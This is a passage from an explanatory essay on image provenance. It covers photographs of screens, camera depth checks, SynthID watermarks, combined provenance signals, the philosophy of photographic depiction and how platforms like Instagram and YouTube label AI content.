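In *Realism in film (and other representations)*, Robert Hopkins applies Walton's account to fiction films, which have two layers of representation. The moving images record actors on a set, and the actors play out a story. The images are transparent to the actors and the set but not to the story, because only the first layer is photographic. By the same reasoning, a photograph of a painted portrait lets us see the canvas but not the sitter, because what the painting shows depends on the painter's beliefs. A photograph of a photograph should let us see the original subject, since neither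 step depends on anyone's beliefs, but the man's photograph lets us see only his monitor.

Currie makes a related distinction between what a photograph is a trace of and what someone uses it to represent. *Identifying Documentary; Against the Trace Account* gives his example of *Casablanca*, whose images are traces of Humphrey Bogart but represent the character Rick Blaine. Similarly, the recapture is a trace of a monitor, and the man uses it to represent a flood. Unlike cinema audiences, who know they are watching an actor, his viewers don't know they are looking at a photograph of a screen.

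People seem to think a photograph is of whatever was in front of the camera. In *Screen Performers Playing Themselves*, Crippen reports asking people about pictures of Jesus. They said that two paintings in which he looked quite different were both of Jesus, but overwhelmingly said that film stills of two actors playing him were of two different men. This habit protects viewers when they can tell they are looking at an actor, but it misleads them with a recapture because they are wrong about what was in front of the camera.

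Hopkins's account of film suggests why the monitor is easy to miss. In a drawing of a statue of a man, we usually see the statue in the drawing and the man in the statue. With films, he suggests, the middle layer can drop out, so that we see the story in the images without seeing actors or sets. A forger who crops out the monitor's frame wants the same effect. In *Originally Nested*, Terrone (2013) separates physical transparency, which needs a causal chain from the scene to the picture, from phenomenal transparency, which needs only the impression of looking through a surface. The recapture gives viewers the impression of looking through the picture at a street, though no causal chain connects such a street to the picture.

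This is awkward for Hopkins's claim in *Factive Pictorial Experience* that traditional photographs are necessarily accurate when everything works as it should. In the man's photograph, the lens, the sensor and the signature all worked, yet viewers see a flood that never happened. Hopkins could reply that something has gone wrong if viewers can't tell that the subject is a monitor. That seems fair, but then a certificate for the camera can't guarantee that everything worked.

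### Sony's depth check

Sony (2025) announced that its cameras embed a C2PA signature and depth information in the image at the moment of capture. Sony's verification service can then use the depth information to check whether the subject was three-dimensional or a flat picture on a screen.

Sony treats its depth technology as proprietary, but there is a well-known way to measure depth through a single lens, which many cameras use for focusing. Light from an out-of-focus point lands in slightly different places depending on whether it came through the left or right half of the lens. If the camera is focused at distance $z_0$, the shift for a point at distance $z$ is

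$$d=k\left(\frac{1}{z_0}-\frac{1}{z}\right),$$

where $k$ increases with the focal length and the width of the lens opening. On any flat surface, even a tilted one, $1/z$ changes at a steady rate across the picture, so the shifts follow the simple pattern $d=a+bu+cv$, where $u$ and $v$ are the horizontal and vertical positions in the picture. Software can find the values of $a$, $b$ and $c$ that fit best and measure what is left over. A monitor leaves almost nothing, whereas a street with parked cars and lampposts leaves a lot, if the camera can measure it.

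Depth measurements often can't distinguish a real scene from a photographed screen, because the shift they rely on can be too small. With a 50 mm lens at f/2 on a 33-megapixel full-frame camera, focused on a face 2 metres away, a wall a metre behind the face shifts by about 18 light detectors. With the same lens and camera at f/8, focused on a car 50 metres away, a house 100 metres away shifts by only about a quarter of a detector. If Sony's method is similar, distant views in bright light would be among the hardest cases. Stout reports that Sony's system may be unable to reach a verdict in some conditions.

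The check works on ten cameras: the Alpha 1, 1 II, 7 IV, 7 V, 7R V, 7R VI, 7S III and 9 III, and the FX3 and FX30. Photographers upload a signed picture to Camera Verify, which issues a report as a web page they can link to. The report shows that a Sony camera took the picture and when. It also names its issuer, summarises any edits and gives the depth result if there is one. As of December 2026, individuals can use the service only for still photographs, but news organisations can also use it for video. On top of the annual signing licence, Sony offers credits for issuing reports: one a month free, 30 for $7.99 or 100 for $19.99.

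Photographers can choose which items appear in the report, apart from some compulsory ones. This lets them prove how they made a picture without publishing the original. But unless the depth result is compulsory, viewers may not be able to tell whether a missing result means that the camera couldn't measure the depth or that the photographer chose to omit it.

A flat result doesn't mean that a picture is fake, either. A letter, a mural and a brick wall photographed from straight in front are all flat. Conversely, if a man stood in front of a large monitor showing a generated flood, the camera would correctly find depth in the scene. Film studios already photograph actors in front of LED walls that display computer-generated scenery. A single verdict for the whole picture can't separate the man from the water behind him, though a map of the measured depths might.

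Sports Video Group's *Sony Electronics Launches Industry First Video-Compatible Camera Authenticity Solution for News Media* (2025) describes the video version as verifying "actual, existing subjects". This description overstates what is verified, because a plaster model is also an actual, existing object. Sony's own phrase, "a real, three-dimensional subject", is closer to what the cameras measure, as long as readers don't put much weight on "real".

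### Looking for traces of a screen

Software can also look for signs of a screen in the picture itself, which works with any camera. A monitor's grid of pixels rarely lines up with the camera's grid of detectors. If each monitor pixel covers 1.05 detectors, the two grids drift out of alignment and back every 21 detectors, which can produce faint bands called moiré. Recaptured pictures may also have softer edges, uneven lighting, shifted colours and signs that software has adjusted their tones twice.

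*Mitigating S-RAHA* (Sood, Natgunanathan and colleagues, 2026) reviews several detectors of this kind. One combined 136 measurements of blur, colour and texture and was right about 97.2% of the time, but the pictures were low-resolution. Another used only two measurements of edge blur and caught more than 99% of recaptures, though its developers tested it only on LCD screens in controlled conditions. Detectors often do worse with screens and cameras they weren't trained on, and 4K and OLED displays leave fewer traces.

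Sood and colleagues built a detector for dating and messaging apps to stop people from photographing a private picture on a screen and forwarding the copy. On 450 test pictures, it wrongly flagged 1.78% of the originals and missed 0.89% of the recaptures. If half the pictures were originals, it made four false alarms and two misses. These are too few to estimate the rates precisely, and the true miss rate could easily be 3%.

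Even if the reported rates held everywhere, most flags could be wrong where recaptures are rare. Suppose a platform checks a million signed photographs, a thousand of them recaptures. The detector would catch about 991 of the recaptures but also flag about 17,800 ordinary photographs, so only about one flag in nineteen would be correct. That is good enough for choosing which pictures a person should examine, but much too unreliable for automatically labelling them as fake.

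Signed capture helps the detector slightly, because a forger can't edit the moiré out of a signed picture, as he could with an unsigned one, without breaking the signature or adding an entry to the record. But he can still take two hundred photographs from slightly different distances and keep one that the detector accepts. Sood and colleagues assume an attacker with ordinary smartphones, but a forger who wants to fool a newspaper may buy better equipment. Apple's private fraud score may not stop him, because the raw readings do come from one of Apple's sensors.

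### Models, staged events and captions

Instead of photographing a monitor, a forger could build a model street in a tray, add water and toy cars, and photograph it from 30 centimetres away. The model would pass the depth check because it is three-dimensional. A record of distances could expose it, since real parked cars wouldn't fit that close to the lens. But distances wouldn't expose a man in a good mask of a government minister, because he is the right size and shape. His photograph passes all four tests as a picture of a man in a mask. It also passes the likeness test as a picture of the minister, because viewers have confused two things that look alike.

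Currie discusses someone who stages a crime scene and photographs it to persuade people that a crime took place. He holds that the photograph is "not intrinsically misleading", because the staged scene existed and looked the way the photograph shows it, and that the person who presented the photograph caused the mistake. He seems right about who is to blame, but an editor wants to know whether a crime took place, and even a perfect record of the capture can't establish that.

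A caption can mislead people even when the photograph isn't staged. In another of Currie's examples, a photograph presented as showing a fruit vendor actually shows a man waiting for a bus with a lot of groceries. *Pictures, Titles, Depictive Content* (Walton, 2011) helps explain why such a caption is persuasive. Its examples are mostly paintings and drawings, such as Paul Klee's *The Singer of the Comic Opera*. The marks alone show a woman, and the title makes her an opera singer. Viewers who know the title look at her differently, and may notice theatrical gestures or search for them. Similarly, the caption could make the man's groceries look like stock, and viewers might feel they had seen that he was a vendor when they had only read it.

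Reliable records of time and place would catch some of these errors. *Identifying Documentary* imagines a film that uses footage of Hitler speaking in Munich in 1935 to show him speaking in Berlin in 1934. Either a trustworthy date or a trustworthy location would expose the substitution. The location record must be protected against editing, unlike the location field in the Pixel photograph that Golaszewski and colleagues altered.

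However, recapture can defeat both records. If the man opens a real photograph of last year's flood and photographs his monitor today, the signed time is today's. He could also take a laptop to the town and photograph its screen there to get a genuine location. Apple's two time-stamps would show roughly when he photographed the laptop, but not when the street flooded. A time record therefore protects against old pictures only if something else, such as a depth check, rules out a photograph of a screen.

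The recorded time and place don't help detect the staged crime, because it may have been staged on the claimed street on the claimed night. They also don't show who was behind the mask, or whether the man with the groceries was selling them. Pictures taken a few minutes earlier or later might answer these questions, and so might a witness.

### What "real-life source" can mean

IPTC's definition of digitalCapture requires a camera to have captured the picture from a "real-life source". Read literally, the definition includes photographs of a monitor, since a monitor is a physical object. IPTC has separate values for screenshots and scanned prints, but a camera that fills in its source value automatically doesn't check whether it is photographing another picture.

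A stricter definition could exclude any source that is itself a picture. It would exclude a photograph of a painting in a gallery and, if read strictly, a photograph of a mother at a protest holding up a portrait of her missing son. Both are honest records of a scene that includes a picture. The man's photograph of his monitor would also have been honest if he had captioned it as a photograph of his monitor.

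Under this definition, the source field can therefore establish only that light from some physical object in front of the lens formed the picture. If a photographer also claims that the object was a street, a depth result can sometimes support her claim, but it should be recorded separately, with its own chance of being wrong. If the source field seemed to confirm that the street was real, a forger could photograph a street scene on a monitor and get the camera to sign a false claim.

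## Watermarks on generated images

If someone photographs a generated image of a flood on a monitor, a camera that signs its photographs will accurately record that it took the picture, but that record won't show viewers that the flood was generated. The company whose model generated the image can help by hiding a watermark in its pixels. A detector might then find the watermark in the signed photograph, if enough of it survives the monitor and the lens.

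### How SynthID works

Google announced its image watermark, SynthID, in August 2023. In *SynthID-Image* (2025), Gowal, Bunel and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that SynthID has marked more than ten billion images and video frames. One neural network, the encoder, adds the watermark, and another, the decoder, scores how strongly it shows in each picture. The encoder runs after the image is generated, so it works with any generator and Google can offer it to other companies.

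Google trains the two networks together. In each round, the encoder marks a picture $x$ to produce $f(x)$. The training software then crops, compresses, rotates or otherwise alters both versions, and the decoder $g$ has to tell which one has the watermark. The software adjusts both networks to reduce the decoder's mistakes, which amounts to solving

$$\min_{f,g}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(g(\tau(f(x))),+1)+\ell(g(\tau(x)),-1)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,f(x))\le\epsilon.$$

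Nobody designs the watermark's pattern by hand. In the formula, $\tau$ is a random alteration, and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. An answer of $+1$ means marked and $-1$ means unmarked. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many pictures and alterations. The function $d$ measures how different the two versions of a picture look, and $\epsilon$ is the largest difference Google will accept. A larger $\epsilon$ would make the watermark sturdier but easier to see.

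The developers checked whether people could see the watermark by comparing marked and unmarked versions of images side by side. They aimed for the marked version to be picked only 40 to 60% of the time, which is close to guessing. Nearly uniform images are hard to mark invisibly, and Gowal and colleagues note that a system can leave them unmarked.

The watermark can also carry a short message. SynthID-O, the version for Google's partners, fits 136 bits into a 512 by 512 pixel image, which is enough to identify the generator or the customer.

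Google sets the decoder's threshold after training. One method in the paper compares a picture's score with the scores of $n$ pictures known to be unmarked:

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of unmarked pictures that score at least as high}}{n+1}.$$

If 4 out of 9,999 unmarked pictures score at least as high, $p$ is 5/10,000, or 0.0005. A detector that flags a picture only when $p$ is 0.001 or less will flag at most one unmarked picture in a thousand on average, if the pictures people check resemble those in the comparison set. The detector can also compare the score with those of marked pictures, and give no result when the score doesn't clearly fit either group.

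### How often a flag is right

A detector's detection rate is the share of marked images that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of unmarked images that it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging an image raises both rates.

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O on 10,000 pictures with thirty common alterations, using a threshold set for a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It detected 99.98% of the marked pictures when the alterations varied in strength and 99.72% when all were at their most severe. Its worst result was 98.06%, for several severe alterations combined. The best rival, WAM, detected 90.62% with varying alterations and 83.37% with severe ones. Google chose the alterations and had trained SynthID to withstand similar ones, so the comparison may favor SynthID, but its lead is large.

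As with the recapture detector, most flags can be wrong even at these rates if few of the checked pictures have a watermark. Google says it receives a million verification requests a day, according to BriefTea's *Real or AI?*. The table applies SynthID-O's rates to a million pictures.

| Share of pictures with a watermark | Marked pictures flagged | Unmarked pictures flagged | Share of flags that are right |
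|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99,980 | 900 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,998 | 990 | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |

Someone who checks only pictures she already suspects is probably near the top of the table. A company that scans every family snapshot on its servers could be near the bottom. Gowal and colleagues expect detectors to check most of what people share online. Such a company can use a stricter threshold. With one false positive per million unmarked pictures, the bottom row would have about 100 correct flags and one wrong one, though the detector would probably miss more marked pictures.

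In October 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google then updated the tool. Five cases can't establish an error rate, and some of the posters may have been mistaken, since an aide could have tidied a picture with an AI eraser without telling anyone. But even if the label was correct, it was unhelpful, because "made or edited" covers both a wholly invented picture and a slightly tidied one.

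### OpenAI and Apple adopt the watermark

OpenAI was already attaching Content Credentials to its images when it added the SynthID watermark on 19 May 2026. The watermark covers images from ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and the OpenAI API. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes the watermark as a backup for when an image loses its signed Content Credentials.

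OpenAI also opened a public tool that looks for both signals in the company's own images, and later gave developers access to the same check. A sample result in its developer documentation lists the signals separately, showing a trusted record but no SynthID watermark. If the public tool finds neither signal, the result is inconclusive.

Apple (2026) announced in June that it would add SynthID to generated images and to photographs edited with its AI tools. The feature arrived in the autumn with iOS 27.2 (Chawake, 2026, *iOS 27.2 adds hidden SynthID watermark to AI images*). Pixel Magazine's *iOS 27.2 marca fotos editadas por IA com marca‑de‑água invisível* (2026) lists the tools that apply the watermark. Image Playground and Image Wand generate pictures, while Clean Up removes objects from photographs, Extend adds to their edges, and Spatial Reframing shifts their viewpoint. When the public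 detector launched in October, Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* page listed Apple as a partner whose watermarks the detector would recognise "soon".

Apple limits how much its editing tools can change. According to *Apple's Camera Chief Thinks AI Can Give You Superpowers*, Clean Up can't remove the main subject, and Extend can enlarge a picture only once, by 25%. If that refers to area, a model generated one fifth of the finished picture. Many of Apple's watermarks will therefore be on pictures that came mostly from a camera.

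### What a detected watermark shows

A detected watermark indicates that a picture has been through a marking product, but the picture may still come from a real scene. In Google's test, SynthID-O marked 10,000 pictures from ImageNet, a standard research collection made up largely of ordinary photographs, and then detected the marks almost every time.

Suppose a detector finds the same watermark in three pictures of a flooded street. The first was generated from a text prompt, so it is not evidence about any real street, and a viewer is right to take the watermark as a warning.

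The second image is the resident's real photograph, from which she removed a floating plastic bag with Clean Up. The tool filled the gap with generated water, so the picture is unreliable about that small patch. It is still good evidence of how high the water came on the car doors, and an insurance assessor who rejected it because of the watermark would lose that evidence.

In the third picture, someone has used a generative tool to replace a parked car in the resident's photograph with an ambulance, to suggest that the flood trapped an emergency crew. The water and the houses still come from the original photograph, but the ambulance doesn't. A reporter could use the picture to estimate the depth of the water if she knew which part was false, but if she didn't, she would be badly wrong about what happened to the ambulance service.

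A yes or no from the detector can't distinguish these pictures. If the company keeps a signed record that marks the edited region, the hidden message could lead to it. Watermarks can also mark regions directly. WAM, SynthID's closest rival in Google's test, can watermark separate areas of a picture, so an editing tool could mark only the ambulance. This would be much more useful to the viewer, though WAM was less reliable after ordinary alterations.

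### Removal and generators that don't mark

Google's detection rates are for images that have undergone ordinary changes such as compression, not deliberate attempts to remove the watermark. Young and colleagues cite research in which watermark removal was nearly perfect, with little loss of picture quality, and expect skilled attackers to defeat even the best invisible watermarks. The EBU, a broadcasters' association, warns that people have made tools they say can remove SynthID. Some of those claims may be exaggerated, but Gowal and colleagues say perfect security is impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive.

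Someone who wants to deceive people may not need to remove a watermark, because he can use a generator that never adds one. Young and colleagues say that malicious content from open-source models won't carry a watermark. The makers of many other image tools have little incentive to adopt the standards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID*.

A negative result is therefore least useful for the pictures that viewers worry about most, those made to deceive. Suppose half the pictures a fact-checker receives are generated, and detectors would find a watermark in 60% of those. If they find none in one picture, the chance that it is generated falls from 50% to 29%. But if most of the generated pictures come from people trying to fool the fact-checker, detectors might find a watermark in only 10% of them, and a negative result would lower the chance only to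 47%.

General AI detectors, which look for traces of generation instead of a deliberate mark, can help with the rest. Young and colleagues estimate that Microsoft's detectors are about 95% accurate on known generators when nobody has tried to fool them. But on difficult tests, fewer than 70% of the images that off-the-shelf detectors flagged were actually generated. Attacks have reduced the share of deepfakes that some detectors catch to below 30%.

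### Microsoft's tests of combined signals

Since each signal can fail, Young and colleagues examined what happens when a company uses three together. They assume that it generates a picture on secure servers, signs a record, adds a watermark and stores a fingerprint, with databases that link all three. They then list what a checking tool might find after people have edited or attacked the picture. There are three possible results for the record and five each for the watermark and the fingerprint, from which they identify 60 distinct combinations. (Multiplying the numbers gives 75, but presumably some results can't occur together.)

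Only 20 of the 60 give high confidence. In all 20, either the signed record is still attached, with a valid signature and a hash that matches the file, or a valid watermark leads to a stored record whose hash matches the file.

Both situations require an exact hash match, and the watermark is used only to find the record. If a website strips the record and shrinks the picture, the watermark may still lead to the stored copy, but the hash no longer matches, so confidence is low. A fingerprint match alone never gives high confidence, and Gowal and colleagues add that false matches become more common as the database grows.

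Young and colleagues would prefer public tools to show only these high-confidence results, but Google's and OpenAI's tools also report a watermark on its own. The companies are partly answering different questions. High confidence in the Microsoft report means that the file is exactly the one the company signed and that nobody has changed the record. A watermark can't establish that, but it can be strong evidence that a picture passed through a product that adds watermarks. For a picture copied from social media, this may be all anyone can find out, so hiding the watermark result seems too strict.

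Microsoft's caution makes more sense if we consider how someone could discredit a real photograph. Suppose a photograph shows a police officer hitting a protester. A supporter of the officer could open it in an AI editing tool and change a small patch of sky. The tool would add a genuine watermark and an accurate record of the edit. A checking site that read only the watermark could then report that the picture was AI-generated or modified, and the supporter could circulate that result as proof that the photograph was fake.

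Young and colleagues call this a reversal attack, and recommend showing the edited region and, where possible, a thumbnail of the original. Viewers could then see that the edit changed the sky but left the policeman's arm as the camera recorded it. They also describe someone who uses a real photograph to generate a similar picture, then cites the similar picture's AI result to cast doubt on the real one. They trust only a signature on the original photograph to protect against this.

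### Magnus's argument about Lincoln

A watermark identifies a picture's maker, but it doesn't show whether a generated picture could depend on a real subject as a photograph does. The picture of an imaginary street clearly doesn't, but the answer is less clear for pictures of real things that the user names. Magnus asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for "Abraham Lincoln in a funny hat" and got a recognisable Lincoln with something like a pom-pom on the back of his head.

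If Magnus had drawn Lincoln, the drawing would have reflected what he believed about Lincoln's face. For the generated picture he supplied only a short description, and the face would have been the same even if he had privately believed that Lincoln had a snub nose. The programmers' beliefs about data and algorithms shaped the result, but their beliefs about Lincoln did not. The picture still depends on Lincoln. If Lincoln had lost his nose as a boy, the photographs in the training data would have shown this, and the generated face would probably have looked different too.

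The generated image's indirect connection to Lincoln doesn't alone rule out classing it with photographs, just as it didn't for a photograph of a photograph. By the belief test, the generated image belongs with photographs rather than paintings.

Magnus thinks this conclusion is wrong but finds it surprisingly hard to rebut. A user who generates many pictures and keeps the best likeness brings her own beliefs back in, but Magnus used the first result. The training data probably included paintings of Lincoln, but a developer could train a generator on photographs alone. Magnus accepts the objection based on Walton's likeness condition. When he changed the name in the prompt to "Ehbruham Lynkon", the man in the picture no longer looked much like Lincoln, whereas misspelling a person's name doesn't change how they look in a photograph.

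This is a good objection to generators that use text, but it doesn't explain everything that is missing. A model trained on photographs of one man, without captions or prompts, couldn't confuse names, but its pictures wouldn't show how he looked on a particular day. Samsung's Moon network had much the same limitation.

The captions also cause a problem that Magnus doesn't pursue, because somebody had to identify the man in the training photographs as Lincoln. If everyone had mistaken a double for him, the generator would draw the double whenever a user asked for Lincoln. But a photograph of Lincoln is still a photograph of him even if everyone who sees it thinks he is someone else.

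### A famous building and a private person

Magnus's argument works best for subjects that many people have photographed. Suppose a user asks for a picture of Notre-Dame in Paris, wrongly believing that the cathedral has one bell tower. The generator will probably draw two, because the training photographs show two. So the picture depends on the building's general shape, not on her beliefs.

The connection is weaker for detail. A row of 28 stone kings runs above the cathedral's doors, but a generator might draw 24 or 31 without making the picture look wrong. The image has no connection to a particular day, because a generator, like AI zoom, can supply permanent features but can't show what has changed. The cathedral's spire burned down in April 2019, but a model trained on earlier photographs would still draw it if asked for the cathedral in May 2019.

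For a private person, even the general connection between the picture and the person usually disappears. If the user types the name of a neighbour whose photographs weren't in the training data, the generator draws a stranger, perhaps of an age or background that the name suggests. A change in the neighbour's appearance would make no difference to the picture. Adding a description improves the likeness, but it then depends on what the user believes about the neighbour, as a sketch would.

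Many generators accept a reference photograph. If a user supplies one of a neighbour, the face in the generated image can depend on her actual appearance, independently of what the user believes about her. This applies only to what the photograph recorded. If the generator places her at a protest, the image may be fair evidence of the shape of her nose, but it is no evidence that she was there.

### New views computed from photographs

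Some computed pictures have a much stronger connection with a scene. Suppose an insurance assessor takes 200 photographs of a living room after a pipe bursts, and software computes the view from a corner where nobody stood. The software matches details such as the edge of a picture frame across the photographs, and uses them to work out where the camera was each time. It then builds a three-dimensional model of coloured points, and adjusts them until views of the model match the photographs. To find the colour $C$ of one pixel in the new view, it follows the line of sight into the model:

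$$C=\sum_i T_i\,\alpha_i\,c_i,\qquad T_i=\prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j).$$

Here $c_i$ is the colour of the $i$th point along the line, $\alpha_i$ is its opacity, and $T_i$ is the share of light that gets past the points in front of it. If the first solid thing on the line is a water stain on the wallpaper, nearly all the pixel's colour comes from the stain.

No camera recorded this view, but its colours came from light in the room. If the stain had been larger, the photographs and the computed view would have shown a larger stain, whatever the assessor believed. The typical mistakes also involve things that look alike. For example, the software may treat a mirror as a window into another room. If somebody moved a cup halfway through, the view may show two faint cups, like the ghosts in a badly merged phone photograph. For surfaces that the camera recorded well, the view does about as well on the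 four tests as an ordinary photograph.

The difficulty is with surfaces that no photograph recorded, where the software has to leave a hole or invent something. Apple's Spatial Reframing often faces this problem, because it can start from a single photograph. Apple says that it generates new content only where the perspective has shifted. If the viewpoint moves sideways by a distance $b$, an object at distance $z$ moves across the picture by $fb/z$ pixels, where $f$ is the focal length measured in pixels. Moving past a chair at distance $z_1$ therefore exposes a strip of the wall behind it, at distance $z_2$, with a width of

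$$fb\left(\frac{1}{z_1}-\frac{1}{z_2}\right).$$

If a picture 4,000 pixels wide with $f=2{,}700$ shows a chair 1 metre away and a wall 3 metres away, moving the viewpoint 10 centimetres exposes a strip of wall 180 pixels wide, or 4.5% of the picture's width. A model with only this picture has to invent whatever was there, including any stain. With 200 photographs of the scene, another one would probably show that part of the wall.

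The captured parts can be wrong too. Engadget's *iOS 27 gets new AI photo editing tools* notes that the feature works with any photo, so for many pictures the software must estimate distances from one flat image, partly from what it has learned about other rooms. If it estimates the chair's distance as 1.5 metres instead of 1, it moves the chair 180 pixels instead of 270. The chair then appears 90 pixels from where a real camera would have shown it, even though every pixel of it may have come from the sensor.

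Apple adds the same kind of watermark to a reframed photograph as to a picture made from a prompt. If the assessor used a reframed view in a report, the watermark wouldn't show which parts of the wall a model had generated. She should attach the original photographs and outline the parts of the view that don't appear in any of them.

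## How platforms and laws turn the record into a label

The insurance assessor can attach her original photographs and outline what the software generated, but someone scrolling through Instagram will read at most a few words beside a picture. The platform chooses those words, and most people will never see more of the signed record, however detailed it is.

### Meta's AI label

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began labelling images "Made with AI" in May 2024. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* traces the policy to a video of President Biden exchanging "I Voted" stickers with his granddaughter, in which someone had looped one moment to suggest inappropriate behaviour. Meta left the video up because its rules covered only AI edits, and its Oversight Board, which reviews such decisions, recommended labels for media that could mislead people. But Meta's label depends on signs of AI, so it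 would have missed the Biden video, since anyone can loop a video with an ordinary editing program.

Meta's systems check files for source values and similar markers that other companies' software writes into them. Photographers soon found Meta's "Made with AI" label on real photographs. Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* describes tests by PetaPixel in which Photoshop's generative fill triggered the label even when the edit was only a "tiny speck". IPTC's source values already distinguished altered photographs from generated pictures, but Meta gave both the same label.

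In July 2024, Meta changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI info", which people could click to learn more. PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024) objected that this would still seem to "punish" photographers who use Photoshop. The new label is less often false than the old one, but only because it is vaguer. That September, Meta moved the label on AI-edited pictures into a menu but kept it in plain view on AI-generated ones. This restored the distinction between edited and generated pictures, at least for viewers who open the menu.

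Few people look further than the label. Over 29 days in October 2024, Instagram displayed it more than a trillion times, and users clicked it or otherwise interacted with it more than 60 million times, or about once in every 17,000 views. Meta counts a view whenever the label appears on a screen, so many users may not have noticed it, and nearly all of those who did saw only its two words.

On 2 December 2026 Meta made the rule stricter. According to KBY Technologies' *Instagram AI Label Rules*, anyone who posts an AI image that people "could reasonably mistake" for a real photo must now label it. If they don't, Meta stops recommending the post, though existing followers can still see it. Accounts that repeatedly fail to label such images can lose recommendations altogether. Creators can add the label or ask for a review. Instagram concedes that its systems "may not always get this right",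 and Hutchinson (2026) warns in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* that more enforcement could mean more false positives.

Meta exempts minor edits, and gives beauty filters, background blur and colour correction as examples. IPTC removed this sort of judgement from its own list in 2024. A beauty filter changes the face, which is usually what a portrait is evidence of, though the person using it may consider the change minor. Removing a speck of dust from the sky should also count as minor, but the file would still contain the marker that caused the trouble in 2024.

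Fstoppers' *Instagram's Optional AI Labels Are Worse Than No Labels at All* points out that tutorials teach people to delete the markers before uploading, so the check catches honest users and misses people who intend to deceive. The new penalty makes this worse, because a photographer whose picture is wrongly flagged loses part of her audience until the review is over, while a forger who has deleted the markers is penalized only if Meta finds him some other way. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, doubts whether Meta will enforce the rule effectively.

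One clear improvement in the change is that Instagram now warns users before they post a picture in which it detects signs of AI. They can tap the warning to see which signals it found and sometimes which tool added them. Viewers would also benefit from seeing this information.

### Labels for camera pictures

YouTube puts the label "Captured with a camera" in a video's expanded description if the file has a record that meets version 2.1 or later of C2PA's standard and nobody has edited the sound or the picture. YouTube tells viewers that a missing label doesn't mean someone altered the video, because the creator may not have used a camera or app that supports the standard.

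The conditions are strict, so few videos will qualify. A creator can lose the label by saving the file to a phone album that doesn't support the standard, and a journalist loses it by blurring a bystander's face. But a viewer who sees the label learns something fairly definite, which she can't from "AI info".

YouTube also carries over a disclosure if a video's Content Credentials indicate that AI generated the entire video. Neither label fits a real video of a flood with an AI-generated ambulance added, so YouTube relies mostly on the creator to disclose the change. YouTube rules videos filmed from a screen ineligible for the camera label but leaves camera makers to detect them, so a forger whose camera can't detect a screen would still get the label.

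Instagram added a "camera capture" label in December 2026. For now it covers only photos and videos taken with Instagram's own camera. Instagram therefore doesn't have to trust other manufacturers, but the label excludes news photographs taken with the Sony and Leica cameras that professionals use.

### What platforms keep

Labels of either kind depend on the platform reading the record. In 2025 Indicator, a publication about online deception, tested this by publishing just over 500 AI-generated posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled about 30% of them. That October the *Washington Post* uploaded one fake video, made with OpenAI's Sora, to eight platforms. Sora attaches Content Credentials, so every platform had a record to read. Only YouTube told users that the video was not real, in a description they had to open.

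The *Post* tested only one video, so its result can't establish a rate, but the generator had marked that video, so a missing mark can't explain the result. Indicator tested enough posts to estimate a rough rate, though its editors chose the posts, and a different selection might have produced a higher or lower rate. Neither test measured how often platforms discard a camera's record from a real photograph, and both came before Meta's stricter rule.

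Young and colleagues want platforms to let users download or explore the whole record, including where somebody edited the picture. They also want C2PA to base its display standards on research, so that the same mark means the same thing on every site. Currently, a person who learns what "AI info" means on Instagram can't apply that knowledge to YouTube.

### How labels change what people believe

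When some pictures have a warning, viewers may conclude that the rest are fine. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) named this *The Implied Truth Effect* and tested it with news headlines. In one experiment, with 1,568 participants, people who saw no warnings considered sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. People who saw warnings on some of the false headlines considered sharing 16.1% of those with a warning and 36.2% of those without one.

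The researchers also tried marking some of the true headlines as true. The figure for unmarked false headlines then fell to 26.9%, slightly lower than with no labels at all, presumably because people could now see that an unmarked headline might not have been checked. Labeling camera pictures might help in the same way. However, these warnings concerned falsehood, and an AI label doesn't, so the effect for images could be larger or smaller.

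Many people treat an "AI" label as a warning of falsehood. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and Britain. The label made people rate headlines as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The drop was about a third as large as the drop from a "false" label, and much of it came from people assuming that AI had written the whole headline. If viewers make the same assumption about pictures, a photographer who removes a speck of dust with a generative tool will lose nearly as much trust as one who invented the scene.

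Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) tested fuller records in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*. They showed 595 people in the US and Britain a feed of social media posts with details of how the pictures were made. These details often led people to doubt deceptive pictures, especially when they showed that somebody had combined several images. But when the record was incomplete or invalid, some people also stopped believing honest pictures. Platforms could therefore easily do harm by showing only "invalid" when a certificate has merely expired.

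### Sorting pictures by proof

Google's answer to the implied truth effect is to stop dividing pictures into AI and not AI. Lynch and Hanna propose dividing media by whether it comes with verifiable proof of how it was made. A generated picture with a good record would then be in the same group as a signed photograph, and viewers would read the record to tell them apart.

Google already displays records in more detail than most companies do. Its Photos app separates edits made with generative AI from other edits. When another company's app has recorded an edit without indicating whether it used AI, Photos displays "May have been edited by AI tools". This wording accurately reports the gap in the record, which a label with only two values cannot do.

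The difficulty with Google's scheme is that the group without proof is so large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people share 1,000 images, 700 captured by cameras and 300 generated by AI models. Records accompany 10% of the captured images (70) and 60% of the generated ones (180). That difference is plausible because many companies have used the standard mainly to mark AI images, as IPTC noted when the Pixel 10 came out. If only 30% of records survive sharing, viewers will find records on 21 captured images and 54 generated ones.

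The other 925 images show no label, and 246 of them, or 26.6%, are generated. The absence of a label should therefore lower a viewer's estimate of the chance that an image is generated only slightly, from 30% to 26.6%. A viewer who assumes an unlabelled image is real will be wrong about one time in four.

The result depends on who signs and what survives. If cameras sign a share $c$ of captured images, generators sign a share $g$ of theirs, and a share $s$ of records survives, then

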